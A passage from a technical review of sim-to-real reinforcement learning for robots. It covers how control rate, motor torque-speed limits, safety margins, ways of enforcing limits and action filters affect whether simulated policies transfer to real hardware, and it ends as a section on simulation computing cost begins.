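If a robot is unstable, its policy can't wait too long between actions. A body balanced 0.5 m above its feet tips over with a time constant of √(0.5 / 9.8), or 0.23 seconds, so an uncorrected small tilt grows by 9 per cent during one policy step at 50 Hz, by 56 per cent at 10 Hz and by 142 per cent at 5 Hz. This roughly matches the results on ANYmal. At 8 Hz the real robot walked at about 1.5 m/s, but in simulated rough terrain the 8 Hz policy did worse than the 10 Hz one because it reacted too slowly. At 5 Hz the real robot could only move slowly and could not recover once it became unstable.

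Contact is the other difficult case. To move a hand at 0.2 m/s, a policy has to place each target about 4 mm ahead at 50 Hz and 20 mm ahead at 10 Hz. If the hand meets an unexpected surface and the controller's stiffness at the fingertip is 1,000 N/m, the hand can press with up to 4 newtons at 50 Hz and 20 newtons at 10 Hz before the policy can respond. In a soft simulated contact, the larger force pushes the hand deeper into the surface, so slower control can increase the overlap that a policy might exploit.

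Bronars and colleagues saw a related loss when they replayed recorded block-stacking commands in simulation. At least 90 per cent of replays succeeded at rates down to 20 Hz, but at 10 Hz the success rate fell in the phases with the most contact.

The control rate can vary while the robot runs. *TARC* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2025) trains policies that choose both an action and how long to hold it, with a small penalty for each decision. On a Unitree Go1 quadruped, the policy ran at 16.7 Hz while the robot stood still, rose to 50 Hz when someone pushed it, and slowed down again once it was steady. In simulation, the policy earned about the same reward as one fixed at 50 Hz while making fewer than half as many decisions. On the real robot, it earned more than the 50 Hz policy. This is consistent with the idea that frequent decisions transfer less well, although the real test used different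 manoeuvres.

Policies fixed at 20 Hz, close to the adaptive policy's average rate, were much less reliable. Their mean rewards over five training runs ranged from 21.5 to 31.7, compared with 29.7 to 30.6 for the adaptive policy. But the adaptive policy is still vulnerable to a push in the middle of a long hold, because it doesn't respond until the hold ends.

In *EvoControl*, Holt, Davchev and colleagues (2025) keep the slow policy but replace the fixed PD controller beneath it with a fast policy that also learns. They argue that putting a slow policy over a PD controller limits the range of behaviour, and their combination earned more reward than existing methods, especially in tasks that need fast reactions for safety. But the fast policy is trained to increase reward and acts at the timescale of simulated contact errors, so it could learn to exploit transients that a fixed PD controller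 only passes on.

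## What is gained by setting joint, velocity and torque limits below the hardware's ratings?

Setting limits below the hardware's ratings mainly protects the robot. The measured gains against exploitation come instead from making the simulated torque limit fall with speed, as a real motor's does. Lowering a constant limit by 10 or 20 per cent only partly accounts for the torque a motor loses as speed rises, and it also rules out torque the motor can deliver at lower speeds. No published experiment appears to have varied the size of this reduction and tested the resulting policies on a robot.

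### What a motor's rating covers

Motors usually have a peak torque rating, which they can deliver briefly, and a continuous rating, which they can hold without overheating. Heat in the windings grows with the square of the torque, so a joint with a continuous rating of 20 newton-metres produces nine times its sustainable heat at 60. A torque limit applied separately at each physics timestep can't account for overheating, because heat builds up over time. Lowering the limit from 60 to 48 newton-metres still allows almost six times the sustainable heat. A penalty on squared torque, like the one in the reward of *Booster Lab* (2026), a training pipeline for the Booster T1 humanoid, addresses heat more directly.

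The peak figure is also less exact than it looks. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, define it as the point where magnetic saturation makes the torque deviate by 20 per cent from a straight-line relation with current. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, include this loss in their simulation:

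delivered torque = commanded torque × (1 − α × commanded torque / peak torque)

α is fitted to measurements. If it were 0.2, a command of 60 newton-metres would deliver 48, and a command of 48 would deliver 40. Lowering the torque limit by 20 per cent, from 60 to 48 newton-metres, would therefore reduce the shortfall from 12 to 8 newton-metres without removing it.

Speed reduces torque much more. A turning motor generates a voltage that opposes its supply, and only the remaining voltage drives current through the windings. The motor equation that Shin and colleagues use can be rearranged as

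available torque = stall torque × (1 − speed / no-load speed)

with the peak torque as an upper cap. The stall torque is what the full voltage would produce at standstill, and the no-load speed is where the opposing voltage cancels the supply. When the motor brakes, the opposing voltage adds to the supply, so the available torque doesn't fall in this way. Robot description files usually leave all of this out and give each joint one constant torque limit and one constant speed limit.

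### What a 10 or 20 per cent margin removes

A joint might have a peak torque of 60 newton-metres, a stall torque of 120 and a no-load speed of 20 radians a second. It can deliver its peak torque up to 10 radians a second, where its power peaks at 600 watts. At 15 radians a second its torque has fallen to 30 newton-metres and its power to 450 watts, and at 20 both are zero.

A simulator with constant limits of 60 newton-metres and 20 radians a second allows a joint to produce 900 watts at 15 radians a second and 1,200 watts at 20. In a 50-millisecond push at 15 radians a second, the joint gains 22 joules more than the real motor could supply. That extra energy is enough to lift a 15 kg robot by 15 cm.

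The table compares several ways to tighten these limits. "False combinations" are torque-speed pairs that the original constant limits allow but the motor can't reach, and "real combinations" are those it can reach. Both columns cover only driving, not braking.

| Limit in the simulator | Highest power allowed | False combinations removed | Real combinations lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, at the ratings | 1,200 W | 0% | 0% |
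| Torque 10% lower | 1,080 W | 19% | 7% |
| Torque 20% lower | 960 W | 36% | 15% |
| Torque and speed 10% lower | 972 W | 51% | 8% |
| Torque and speed 20% lower | 768 W | 84% | 20% |
| Constant, up to the corner of the curve | 600 W | 100% | 33% |
| The torque-speed curve itself | 600 W | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the speed limit is more effective than lowering the torque limit, because the torque and speed combinations that the simulator allows but the real motor cannot produce are all at high speed. Simulating the motor's torque-speed curve removes all of these combinations and none that the motor can produce, so lowering constant limits is a poor substitute for it.

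*Booster Lab* measures the torque-speed curves of the T1's motors and sets constant torque and speed limits at the point where each curve bends, which gives 60 newton-metres and 12.57 radians a second for the knee. This is simple and safe, but the simulated knee can't use the higher speeds that the motor reaches at lower torque.

A margin can also apply to the torque-speed curve. Tao and colleagues assume that the motor can use only 95 per cent of the theoretical voltage. In the example above, this would leave the available torque unchanged below 9 radians a second, but reduce it by a fifth at 15 and by half at 18. A small voltage margin therefore takes effect mostly at high speeds, where constant limits are most wrong. Tao and colleagues don't compare it with a run at full voltage, so its contribution is unknown.

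### Policies trained with and without the curve

The clearest test is in *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 12 kg one-legged robot to do a front flip. A policy trained with constant limits completed the flip in its own simulation. When the same policy was evaluated with the motors' torque-speed curve, the robot rotated too slowly and landed before finishing the turn. The missing torque mattered at take-off and when the knee folded quickly in the air. This closely fits the definition of exploitation, because the behaviour worked only with motors that don't exist. The flip itself didn't require unrealistic torque, since a policy trained with the curve completed it in simulation and on the real robot.

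The best evidence from hardware comes from Shin and colleagues, who trained running policies for KAIST Hound, a 45 kg quadruped, with and without the curve. Both policies reached 6.5 m/s in simulation. On a treadmill, the policy trained with the curve also held 6.5 m/s for the required ten seconds, while the one trained without it held only 4.5 m/s and fell at 5 m/s. Removing the curve reduced speed more than removing the robot's lightweight feet or a reward for an even gait.

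In the same experiment, the policy trained without the curve stayed within the motor's real operating region at speeds below 3 m/s, and imposing the curve afterwards didn't change its score. An engineer training a slow walk would probably gain nothing from either the curve or a margin.

A more detailed curve may bring further gains. Tao and colleagues trained policies for a 36.5 kg quadruped with three motor models and compared them in MuJoCo. The top speed was 11.0 m/s with a constant torque limit, 11.7 m/s with a straight-line curve like the one above, and 12.4 m/s with a curve that also includes the voltage drop across the motor's inductance. Policies trained with the more restrictive models ran faster because they didn't rely on torque that was unavailable in the test. The test probably applied the most detailed curve, which would have favoured the policy trained on it. They report hardware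 speeds only for the full method, which reached 13.2 m/s on a treadmill and 11.65 m/s outdoors.

Some limits depend on more than one joint, so margins on individual joints can't represent them well. Hound's knee motor turns when the hip moves, so Shin and colleagues convert joint torques and speeds into motor values before applying the curve. The quadruped Spot limits the total power of all its motors, and *ZEST* (2026) adds this limit to the simulation for continuous backflips. *ZEST* also shows that constant limits can be too low. The humanoid Atlas has an ankle linkage that makes the available torque depend on the joint's angle, and fixed limits significantly underestimate that torque.

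A neural network can replace such formulas when a motor is too complex for them. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) use one in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* to compute the torques of ANYmal's spring-loaded joints from position commands. Tao and colleagues object that such networks merge several physical effects into a black box, which makes it harder to check where the torque limit lies.

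### The cheetah that left the ground

A torque limit that is safe for one body can be much too high for a lighter one. In *DMAP*, Chiappa, Marin Vargas and Mathis (2022) trained policies to run in simulated bodies whose limb length and thickness changed between attempts, each by up to 50 per cent in the widest setting. When the Half Cheetah's limbs were particularly light, it could move its legs very fast, and the PyBullet physics engine let it travel forwards without touching the ground.

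This can't be a legitimate gait. Once a body is off the ground, leg movements can't change the path of its centre of mass, so it has to fall. The gait would fail in a more accurate simulation, though the HalfCheetah's cartwheeling, described earlier, might still work.

Chiappa and colleagues removed the behaviour by limiting reductions in limb length and thickness to 30 per cent. A rough calculation shows why this could work. For a solid limb of constant density, resistance to rotation about one end is proportional to the thickness squared times the length cubed. The same torque therefore accelerates the limb 32 times as fast if both dimensions are halved, but only about 6 times as fast if both are reduced by 30 per cent.

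They did not report measurements from before and after the change, look for the faulty step in the engine, or try a limit on joint speed. A torque-speed curve might also have worked, since it leaves a motor no driving torque above its no-load speed. But a light limb can still reach that speed within very few timesteps, so a shorter timestep or a minimum limb mass may also be necessary.

### Four ways to impose a limit

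**Clipping** cuts an excessive torque down to the limit before it reaches the simulated joint. Real controllers do the same. *Joint Safety Limits Explained*, a guide to robot control software, gives the example of a joint with a limit of 30 newtons, where the controller truncates any larger command. Clipping alone doesn't penalize excessive commands, so the policy can learn to keep its outputs at the extremes. On Hound, a penalty for abrupt changes in the policy's output helped prevent this. An excessive command produced no more torque than one at the limit but incurred a larger penalty, and the share of commands outside the motor's region settled lower than in training without clipping.

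Clipping a joint's speed or position is riskier than limiting its torque. If a simulator overwrites the speed, the joint slows without any motor torque, and a policy could use this to absorb a hard landing. The controller in the same guide instead enforces its speed limit by restricting the torque that pushes the joint faster and adding damping above the limit.

A simulated end stop can also support a load without motor torque. If a crouch takes 20 newton-metres at the knee, a policy penalized for torque can avoid supplying it by folding the knee against the stop. This exploit is plausible, but no published case seems to exist. Tao and colleagues model the stop as a spring whose stiffness rises rapidly near the end of the range. This softens the impact, but the stop still supports the joint without motor torque. Stops can also fail to hold. In a post on NVIDIA's forum, *Simulation disrespecting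 joint limits*, a user reports that some joints of a 24-joint robot moved past limits meant to be hard.

**A restricted action range** keeps the policy's target positions inside, for example, the middle 90 per cent of the joint's travel, but the joint can still move beyond that range. If the travel is 2 radians, the margin is 0.1 radians at each end. The joint from the section on control rates, with a Kp of 50 and a damping ratio of 1, overshoots by 0.07 radians if it passes a target at the edge of the permitted range at 10 radians a second. At 14 radians a second, it reaches the stop. A policy that benefits from hitting the stop can therefore still learn to swing the joint into it.

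The restriction also limits torque. When the joint is at rest 0.1 radians inside the edge of the permitted range, the policy can command at most 5 newton-metres of outward torque, whatever the motor's rating.

**Ending the episode** when the robot breaks a limit takes away all later reward. If every violation ends the episode, this can prevent learning altogether. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) found in *CaT* that a policy trained this way for the small quadruped Solo-12 earned no reward, perhaps because an untrained robot always breaks some limit. The method also depends on positive rewards. If the average step's reward is negative, the policy does best by breaking a limit as soon as possible.

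*CaT* replaces the certain ending with a probability:

probability of ending = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

The ratio can't exceed 1, and if the robot breaks several limits, only the highest probability applies. For most limits, including torque, p starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.25 during training, so the robot can explore early on. *SoloParkour* (2024), which trains a quadruped to climb obstacles using vision, raises p for its soft constraints in the same way.

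A policy can still benefit from briefly exceeding a limit. If each decision that breaks the limit has a 25 per cent chance of ending the episode, a single violation is worthwhile when it raises the later return by more than a third. Ten violations in a row leave less than 6 per cent of the expected later return, so long violations are rarely worthwhile. Kang and colleagues saw the same problem with penalties, because impacts are so short that a policy may accept an occasional overload for the sake of its long-term return. They therefore also ended the episode with a probability of 50 per cent at extreme loads, so that an overload has to double the later return to be worthwhile.

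**A constraint in the learning algorithm** restricts how often or how far the policy may exceed a limit, separately from the reward. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) assigns a fixed cost to each joint outside its permitted angle, speed or torque and keeps the expected cost below a small threshold. The threshold doesn't apply to each decision separately, so the policy can concentrate its violations in a few decisions. With 1,000 decisions and a threshold of 1 per cent, all 12 joints of a robot could exceed their limits during a ten-decision jump. Because the cost is fixed, they could also exceed them by any amount, unless the simulator also clips the torque.

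Chane-Sane and colleagues compared their method, *CaT*, with an algorithm of this kind on flat ground in simulation, with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres. Over four training runs, the *CaT* policies exceeded the limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the other algorithm's policies, and also earned more reward. On the real robot, *CaT* policies crossed the obstacles in 79 per cent of attempts and again exceeded the limit 0.5 per cent of the time. A version that also made following the commanded speed a constraint succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7 per cent of the time. These figures measure only how well the policies stayed within the limit, and a policy that never exceeds it can still exploit some other error in the simulator.

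### Margins in released configurations

Popular software offers margins but often leaves them off. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.assets.articulation.articulation_cfg*, a soft-limit factor scales the range of joint positions and defaults to 1.0, which means no margin. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* has separate factors for position, speed and torque, all defaulting to 1.0, and penalises joint positions beyond the soft limit. A humanoid motion-tracking configuration on Hugging Face can end an episode when a joint comes close to its position or speed limit, but both options are off.

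Conventional robot control software also leaves stricter limits optional. The documentation for a control library from advrhumanoids includes an example that restricts joints to 90 per cent of their range, but the default is the full range. PlaCo's *Joint, velocity and torque limits* describes a speed-dependent torque limit that users have to switch on.

The real robot may already have a safety margin on its joint limits. ros2_control's *joint_limits::SoftJointLimits Struct Reference* describes soft limits inside the mechanical range, at which a safety controller starts to restrict the joint. If the simulation allows the full range, the policy trains on positions that the real controller will resist, so the simulated limits should match the soft ones.

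### When a margin protects the hardware

A margin below the rated limits protects the robot from motions that it can perform but that would damage it. In *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a legged robot turns its body in flight by moving its legs. Almost nothing resists the legs in the air, so they could move extremely fast. The researchers therefore trained this policy with a no-load speed below the manufacturer's figure. They did this for safety, since the motors could have gone faster, but a lower speed also leaves less room for the kind of error in the cheetah's simulation.

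Industrial-style arms often shut down when they exceed a limit, before any damage occurs. In a remote-control study by Bronars and colleagues, a trial counted as a failure if the Franka arm shut down because it exceeded a position, speed or torque limit. When they trained policies for the same arm in simulation, they added a penalty for violating its real limits. Setting the simulated limits slightly below the real ones makes sense here, since even a small overshoot can end the task.

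A motor torque limit doesn't protect against impacts, because that load comes from the ground. In Kang and colleagues' early trials, an ankle gear broke on the second flip, although the policy had trained with the torque-speed curve. They then penalised the load that contact forces put on the joints. The new policy landed on one corner of the foot and rolled, which lowered the estimated peak torque at the motor from about 21 to 17 newton-metres. It completed eight flips without a failure. Only one gear had broken, so chance or earlier wear may have played a part, but the change in landing is a plausible cause of the improvement.

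Setting limits below the hardware's ratings prevents exploitation only if it excludes motions that are simulated inaccurately. Cutting a motor's torque by 20 per cent at low speed protects its gears and windings, but the simulation was already accurate there. The same cut near the no-load speed removes simulated power that the real motor can't deliver, so the robot loses little performance.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) describes the closest thing to a test of margin size, an experiment in which Abdolhosseini multiplied the torque limits of simulated characters by factors from 0.6 to 1.6. Characters with higher limits earned more reward, and those below a certain factor failed to walk. The experiment had no reference evaluation, so it can't show how much exploitation a lower limit removes. *Learning to Locomote* suggests starting with high limits and lowering them during training. For a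 real robot, the final limits would have to follow the torque-speed curve, minus any margin for heat or wear.

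## What does filtering the policy's actions prevent?

An action filter stops a policy from relying on sudden changes in its commands, which simulated motors follow instantly but real motors can't. Filters usually make a robot's motion much smoother, and they can prevent damage to hardware. But they also delay every command, and a policy can partly undo the filtering by sending larger commands. No published comparison appears to show how much of the reward lost to a filter had come from inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

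### Motors that follow any command

A simulated motor usually delivers the PD controller's torque within the same physics timestep, but in a real motor the command takes time to arrive and the current takes time to build up. This difference matters because the quickest way to move a joint is often bang-bang control, which applies full torque in one direction and then full torque in the other.

Suppose a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kg·m² has to turn by 1 radian and stop, using a torque of 10 newton-metres. If the torque reverses halfway, the movement takes 0.2 seconds. If the policy reverses its command when the joint reaches the halfway point, but the motor responds 20 ms late, the joint stops at 1.44 radians.

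According to *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), policies exploit the simulator by maximising reward with abrupt, jerky motions that work only because simulated motors have unlimited bandwidth, meaning that they can follow commands of any frequency. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the failure of policies on real humanoids to unlimited bandwidth in simulation.

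Jerky commands don't prove that a policy is exploiting its simulator. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) used a toy task without motors or noise, in which each action moved the system by exactly the amount commanded. The best action was the remaining distance to the goal, but the learned policies came close to switching between two extreme actions and oscillated around the goal. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (Xie, Karol and Hodgins, 2026) suggests that exploration can also cause jerky commands. Training adds random noise to the actions so that the policy explores, and the policy learns to reproduce noise that happens to earn a high reward.

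### Low-pass filters and rate limits

The simplest action filter is the first-order low-pass filter:

y(t) = a × y(t − 1) + (1 − a) × u(t)

Here u(t) is the policy's command at step t, y(t) is the command that reaches the PD controller, and a is a number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.8, each output is 80 per cent of the previous output plus 20 per cent of the new command.

If the command rises by one unit per policy step, the output soon rises at the same rate but stays L units behind, so L is the lag in policy steps. Substituting u(t) = t and y(t) = t − L into the formula gives L = a / (1 − a). For a = 0.8 the lag is four policy steps, so at 50 Hz slowly changing commands arrive 80 ms late. The table shows the effect of other values of a at 50 Hz. At the cut-off frequency, the filter shrinks an oscillation to 71 per cent of its size.

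| a | Delay of slow commands | Cut-off frequency | Share of a 25 Hz oscillation that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 ms | 17.6 Hz | 67% |
| 0.5 | 20 ms | 5.8 Hz | 33% |
| 0.8 | 80 ms | 1.8 Hz | 11% |
| 0.9 | 180 ms | 0.8 Hz | 5% |

Researchers use values of a across this range. *Learning Robust, Agile, Natural Legged Locomotion Skills in the Wild* (2023) uses 0.2 for a quadruped and reports smoother motion and better transfer, but gives no figures. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), which teaches a skid-steer loader to balance on two wheels, uses 0.8. The delay for a given value of a depends on the control rate. At 25 Hz, 0.8 gives a delay of 160 ms.

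Engineers specify a Butterworth filter by its cut-off frequency, fc, and its order, n. The share of an oscillation of frequency f that passes is

1 / √(1 + (f / fc)²ⁿ)

For n = 1, this is the continuous-time version of the filter above. *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025) uses it to smooth the commands that a planner tries out. A higher order removes fast oscillations more sharply but delays slow commands longer. With a cut-off of 4 Hz, a first-order filter delays them by 40 ms and a second-order filter by 56 ms.

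A rate limit instead caps how far the command can move in one policy step:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + clip(u(t) − y(t − 1), −d, d)

With d = 0.1 radians at 50 Hz, the target can move at up to 5 radians a second. Slower commands pass without delay, but so do small vibrations. A target that alternates between −0.05 and 0.05 radians at every step stays within the limit, and with a Kp of 50 it applies a torque of 2.5 newton-metres to a stationary joint, in alternating directions. A low-pass filter with a = 0.8 would reduce the torque to 0.3 newton-metres. A controller can use both the limit and a filter. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) trains a flight controller to change its control surfaces by no more than 0.01 degrees per step, and also filters the pitch-rate command inside the controller.

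### A filter that imitates the motors

Yang and colleagues trained a quadruped called Jueying to trot, steer and get up after a fall. At every decision, their system blends eight neural networks with different skills into one policy. They passed the policy's output through a first-order Butterworth filter with a cut-off of 5 Hz, to imitate the frequency response of the real motors. The robot trots at 1.67 Hz, where the filter keeps 95 per cent of an oscillation's amplitude. At 10 Hz, it keeps only 45 per cent.

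They found that this filter and a speed limit described Jueying's motors well enough, because the motors track torque accurately and have a low gear ratio. The resulting policies moved smoothly and ran directly on the robot. However, they support the claim that policies would otherwise have exploited the motors by describing a common problem, not by comparing these policies with ones trained without the filter.

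On the robot, the filter's cut-off was lowered to 3 Hz as a precaution against unexpected jerks. At the trotting frequency, this reduced the share of the signal's amplitude that passed through the filter from 95 to 87 per cent and added 18 ms of delay. The policy made 25 decisions a second, so the extra delay was less than half a policy step.

### Using the same filter in training and on the robot

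A larger mismatch can make a good policy unstable, because a policy learns how quickly the robot responds to its commands. In the toy task, a perfect policy reaches the goal in one step. With a filter of a = 0.8 added, the same policy overshoots the goal by 48 per cent and swings back and forth before it settles. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a trained policy in this task. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a complete loss of control.

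Some policies tolerate a filter they never trained with. The loader's controller worked on the real machine without a filter, and adding one improved its behaviour. Whether a policy tolerates a new filter depends on how much delay it can handle. In the ANYmal experiments described earlier, a 50 Hz policy withstood up to 50 ms of delay in simulation, so an unexpected 80 ms filter would probably have made it fall.

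Training with the filter raises a different problem, because each filter output depends on the previous one. Suppose a joint is momentarily at rest at zero, and the policy commands zero. If the filter's last output was 0.3 radians, its next output is 0.24, and if it was −0.3, the next is −0.24. With a Kp of 50, the joint gets a torque of 12 newton-metres in one direction or the other, although its angle, its velocity and the command are the same in both cases.

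The Markov assumption in reinforcement learning theory is that the current state is enough to predict what happens next. The policy should therefore observe the filter's previous output, y(t − 1), for each joint, or two such numbers for a second-order filter. A history of raw commands is a less efficient substitute, because with a = 0.8, 11 per cent of the filter's output still depends on commands more than ten steps old.

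In preliminary tests by Mysore and colleagues, training with a filter but without this history could fail completely. Adding the history worked on simple tasks but not on their drone. Other robots have needed less, as the next experiment shows.

### What filters did on real hardware

In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) trained a policy to swing up a pendulum hanging from a motorised cart. The unfiltered policy succeeded in simulation, but in the lab it switched the motor from −6.5 to 9.1 volts within 20 ms, which made the cart slip, and a plastic wheel broke within about two seconds. Adding moderate noise to the simulation reproduced this switching, so a simple simulation test could have predicted the problem.

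They then added a first-order filter with a time constant of 0.3 seconds, both in training and in the lab. Since the policy's commands stay between −10 and 10 volts, the filtered voltage can change by at most 67 volts a second, compared with more than 750 in the failed run. The policy still learned, even though the five observations they list for this task don't include the filter's output.

The filter protected the cart but wasn't enough to make the policies transfer to the real pendulum. Those trained without random variation in the simulated parameters failed to get it anywhere near upright. The only one that worked was trained with variations of up to 5 per cent in three motor parameters. A separate policy for keeping the pendulum upright had transferred with neither a filter nor random variation, so the need for a filter depends on the task.

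*Sim2Dust* (Orsula, Geist and colleagues, 2025) compared three filters on a real four-wheeled rover that followed a moving target across gravel. Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration, reported here relative to the unfiltered policy.

| Filter | Jerk | Position error at 5 cm/s | At 15 cm/s | At 25 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.3 cm | 3.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Average of 5 steps | 33% | 2.2 cm | 3.7 cm | 4.2 cm |
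| Fourth-order Butterworth, 2.5 Hz | 39% | 2.8 cm | 4.3 cm | 4.9 cm |
| Savitzky-Golay, 9 steps | 30% | 2.6 cm | 5.0 cm | 64.9 cm |

The policy ran at 25 Hz, so averaging five steps delays slow commands by 80 ms. The rover probably tolerated this delay because it was trained with random action delays of up to 120 ms. Orsula and colleagues blame lag for the failure of the Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a smooth curve to recent commands. Lag may not be the whole explanation, because the rover still followed the target with the Butterworth filter, which delays slow commands by about 170 ms.

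The unfiltered policy was the most accurate on the real rover at the two higher speeds. Its jerkiness stressed the hardware, but its accuracy didn't depend on a simulator flaw. In this case, the filter reduced wear but also made the policy somewhat less accurate, and there is no sign that it removed an exploit.

### Getting past a filter with larger commands

A low-pass filter shrinks fast changes by a fixed proportion, so a policy can compensate by exaggerating them. To get an output of y(t), it has to command

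u(t) = (y(t) − a × y(t − 1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8, a policy must command 1 radian to move the filtered target from 0 to 0.2 radians in one step. To make the target alternate between −0.1 and 0.1 radians, it must alternate between commands of −0.9 and 0.9. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) notes that filtering can lead to larger oscillations in a policy's raw output, as one would expect if policies learn to compensate for the filter.

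Clipping the commands before the filter limits how much the policy can offset the filter by commanding larger movements. If the raw command is clipped to between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, the fastest oscillation reaches the PD controller with an amplitude of only 0.056 radians. If the clipping comes only after the filter, the policy can alternate between −4.5 and 4.5 radians and get the full 0.5 radians in each direction.

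Clipping only after the filter can also leave a joint stuck at its limit. If the filter's internal value has climbed to 5 radians while its clipped output stays at 0.5, a command of zero takes 11 policy steps, or 220 ms, to bring the output below the limit. A rate limit doesn't have this weakness, since a larger command moves the output no further than d. A clip after the filter is still useful when the software adds something to the filtered command. *From Knowing to Doing* (2023), for example, multiplies the filtered output by up to 2, adds a preset motion, and then clips the sum to the permitted range of joint angles.

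Yang and colleagues point out that a filter limits the frequency of the policy's commands but not their size. To discourage large commands, they trained the policy with a smoothing loss equal to the distance between its target and the measured joint positions. The PD controller's torque grows with this distance, so the loss favours smaller torques. Because the loss applies to the network's output before filtering, it also penalises a policy that exaggerates its commands to counteract the filter.

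### Making the policy itself smooth

A filter limits how quickly commands change over time. Another approach, which adds no delay, limits how strongly the policy responds to changes in its observations. Mysore and colleagues do this with CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), which subtracts two penalties from the training objective. The temporal penalty is the difference between the policy's actions in two consecutive states. The spatial penalty is the difference between its actions in a state and in a slightly altered copy of that state.

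A real drone drew 4.9 amperes with a policy trained using CAPS, compared with 22.9 amperes with the best policy from an earlier project, which had used a complicated reward to encourage smoothness. However, the tracking error was higher with CAPS, at 9.3 degrees a second compared with 5.2. The two policies were also trained with different rewards, so CAPS may not account for the whole change.

Their test of each penalty alone is more informative about transfer. With only the temporal penalty, the motor signals were smooth in simulation but about 20 times rougher in flight, by a measure that gives more weight to high frequencies. With both penalties, the signals were about 8 times rougher in flight than in simulation and remained much smoother overall. A policy can therefore act smoothly along the paths it follows in simulation and still overreact to the slightly different states of a real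 robot.

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, use a single penalty. A function is Lipschitz continuous with constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. With K = 2, for example, a sensor error of 0.01 radians can shift the target by at most 0.02. They can't check this for every possible state, so they instead maximise

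expected return − λ × average of ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The gradient is large where a small change in the state strongly changes the choice of action. *DAMP* (2026) uses the same penalty for humanoid walking.

Chen and colleagues compared this method with a low-pass filter and with rewards for smooth motion, using three training runs for each. Lower jitter and energy use are better.

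| Method | Action jitter | Energy use | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.2 | 42.7 | 28.9 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.9 | 32.8 | 25.0 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.7 | 25.9 | 26.6 |
| Lipschitz penalty | 3.2 | 24.6 | 26.0 |

The filter cut jitter by 81 per cent and energy use by 23 per cent, but the Lipschitz penalty did better on both and kept slightly more of the return. Chen and colleagues suggest that the filter dampens exploration during training. The penalty also needs tuning, because at five times the chosen strength the robot became sluggish and the return fell to 16.1.

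The unsmoothed policy earned the most reward, but it was scored in the same simulator used to train it. Its lead could come from simulated motors that respond instantly, or from real agility that the other methods suppress. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) leaves the same question open. In that paper, the policy with the highest return for following a commanded velocity exceeded the smoothness limits in 5 to 8 per cent of time steps. Scoring all the policies in a simulation with a realistic motor response would help distinguish between the two explanations. Chen and colleagues tested only the policies with the Lipschitz penalty in a second simulator and on real humanoids, where they walked smoothly on hard, soft and rough ground.

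A filter can raise the return. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024), a two-legged robot learned to jump in place with a 4 Hz Butterworth filter. Without the filter it still jumped, but it jittered and got a lower return. The reward included smoothness terms, so jitter directly reduced the return. The researchers kept both the filter and the smoothness terms because a filter smooths only the commands, and the robot's body can still oscillate.

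Xie and colleagues argue that filters weaken a robot's response to pushes and can spoil dynamic motions. They penalise the full Jacobian, the table of how much each action changes with each observation, whereas the Lipschitz penalty measures this change in only one random direction per sample. Using a network designed to reduce the computation this penalty needs, they trained a simulated human to do backflips and parkour, and a real quadruped with an arm to hop while swinging the arm.

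Smoothing the policy does not work reliably in every task either. Christmann and colleagues compared seven smoothing methods, with nine training runs each. CAPS barely changed smoothness in three simulated quadruped tasks. Excluding two tasks with erratic results, the best method, which combines a penalty with a modified network, improved smoothness by 26.8 per cent on average and lowered task performance by at most 2.8 per cent. On the real quadruped, domain randomisation alone already made control much smoother, and in two of the three tasks several of the methods were rougher than an ordinary policy trained with domain randomisation. The difference was clearer when someone lifted the robot or turned it over. Ordinary policies produced sudden bursts of fast oscillation, while the best method's policy stopped moving until the robot was back on its feet.

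## How much computing time do finer settings cost in GPU-parallel simulation?

Shorter timesteps and extra solver iterations slow training more when physics already takes a larger share of the computing time. In published measurements, that share ranges from less than a quarter to 99 per cent, so cutting the timestep to a fifth can make training take anywhere from less than twice to almost five times as long. These slowdowns are calculated from measured speeds, because most benchmarks time each task at a single timestep.

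### A cost model

A GPU-parallel simulation moves all its robots forward together. For the whole batch,

time per policy step = decimation × (collision cost + iterations × cost per iteration) + cost of policy and learning

The collision time includes everything the engine does once per timestep, regardless of how many iterations it runs. The last term covers the time to compute actions and rewards, plus each policy step's share of the time to update the network.

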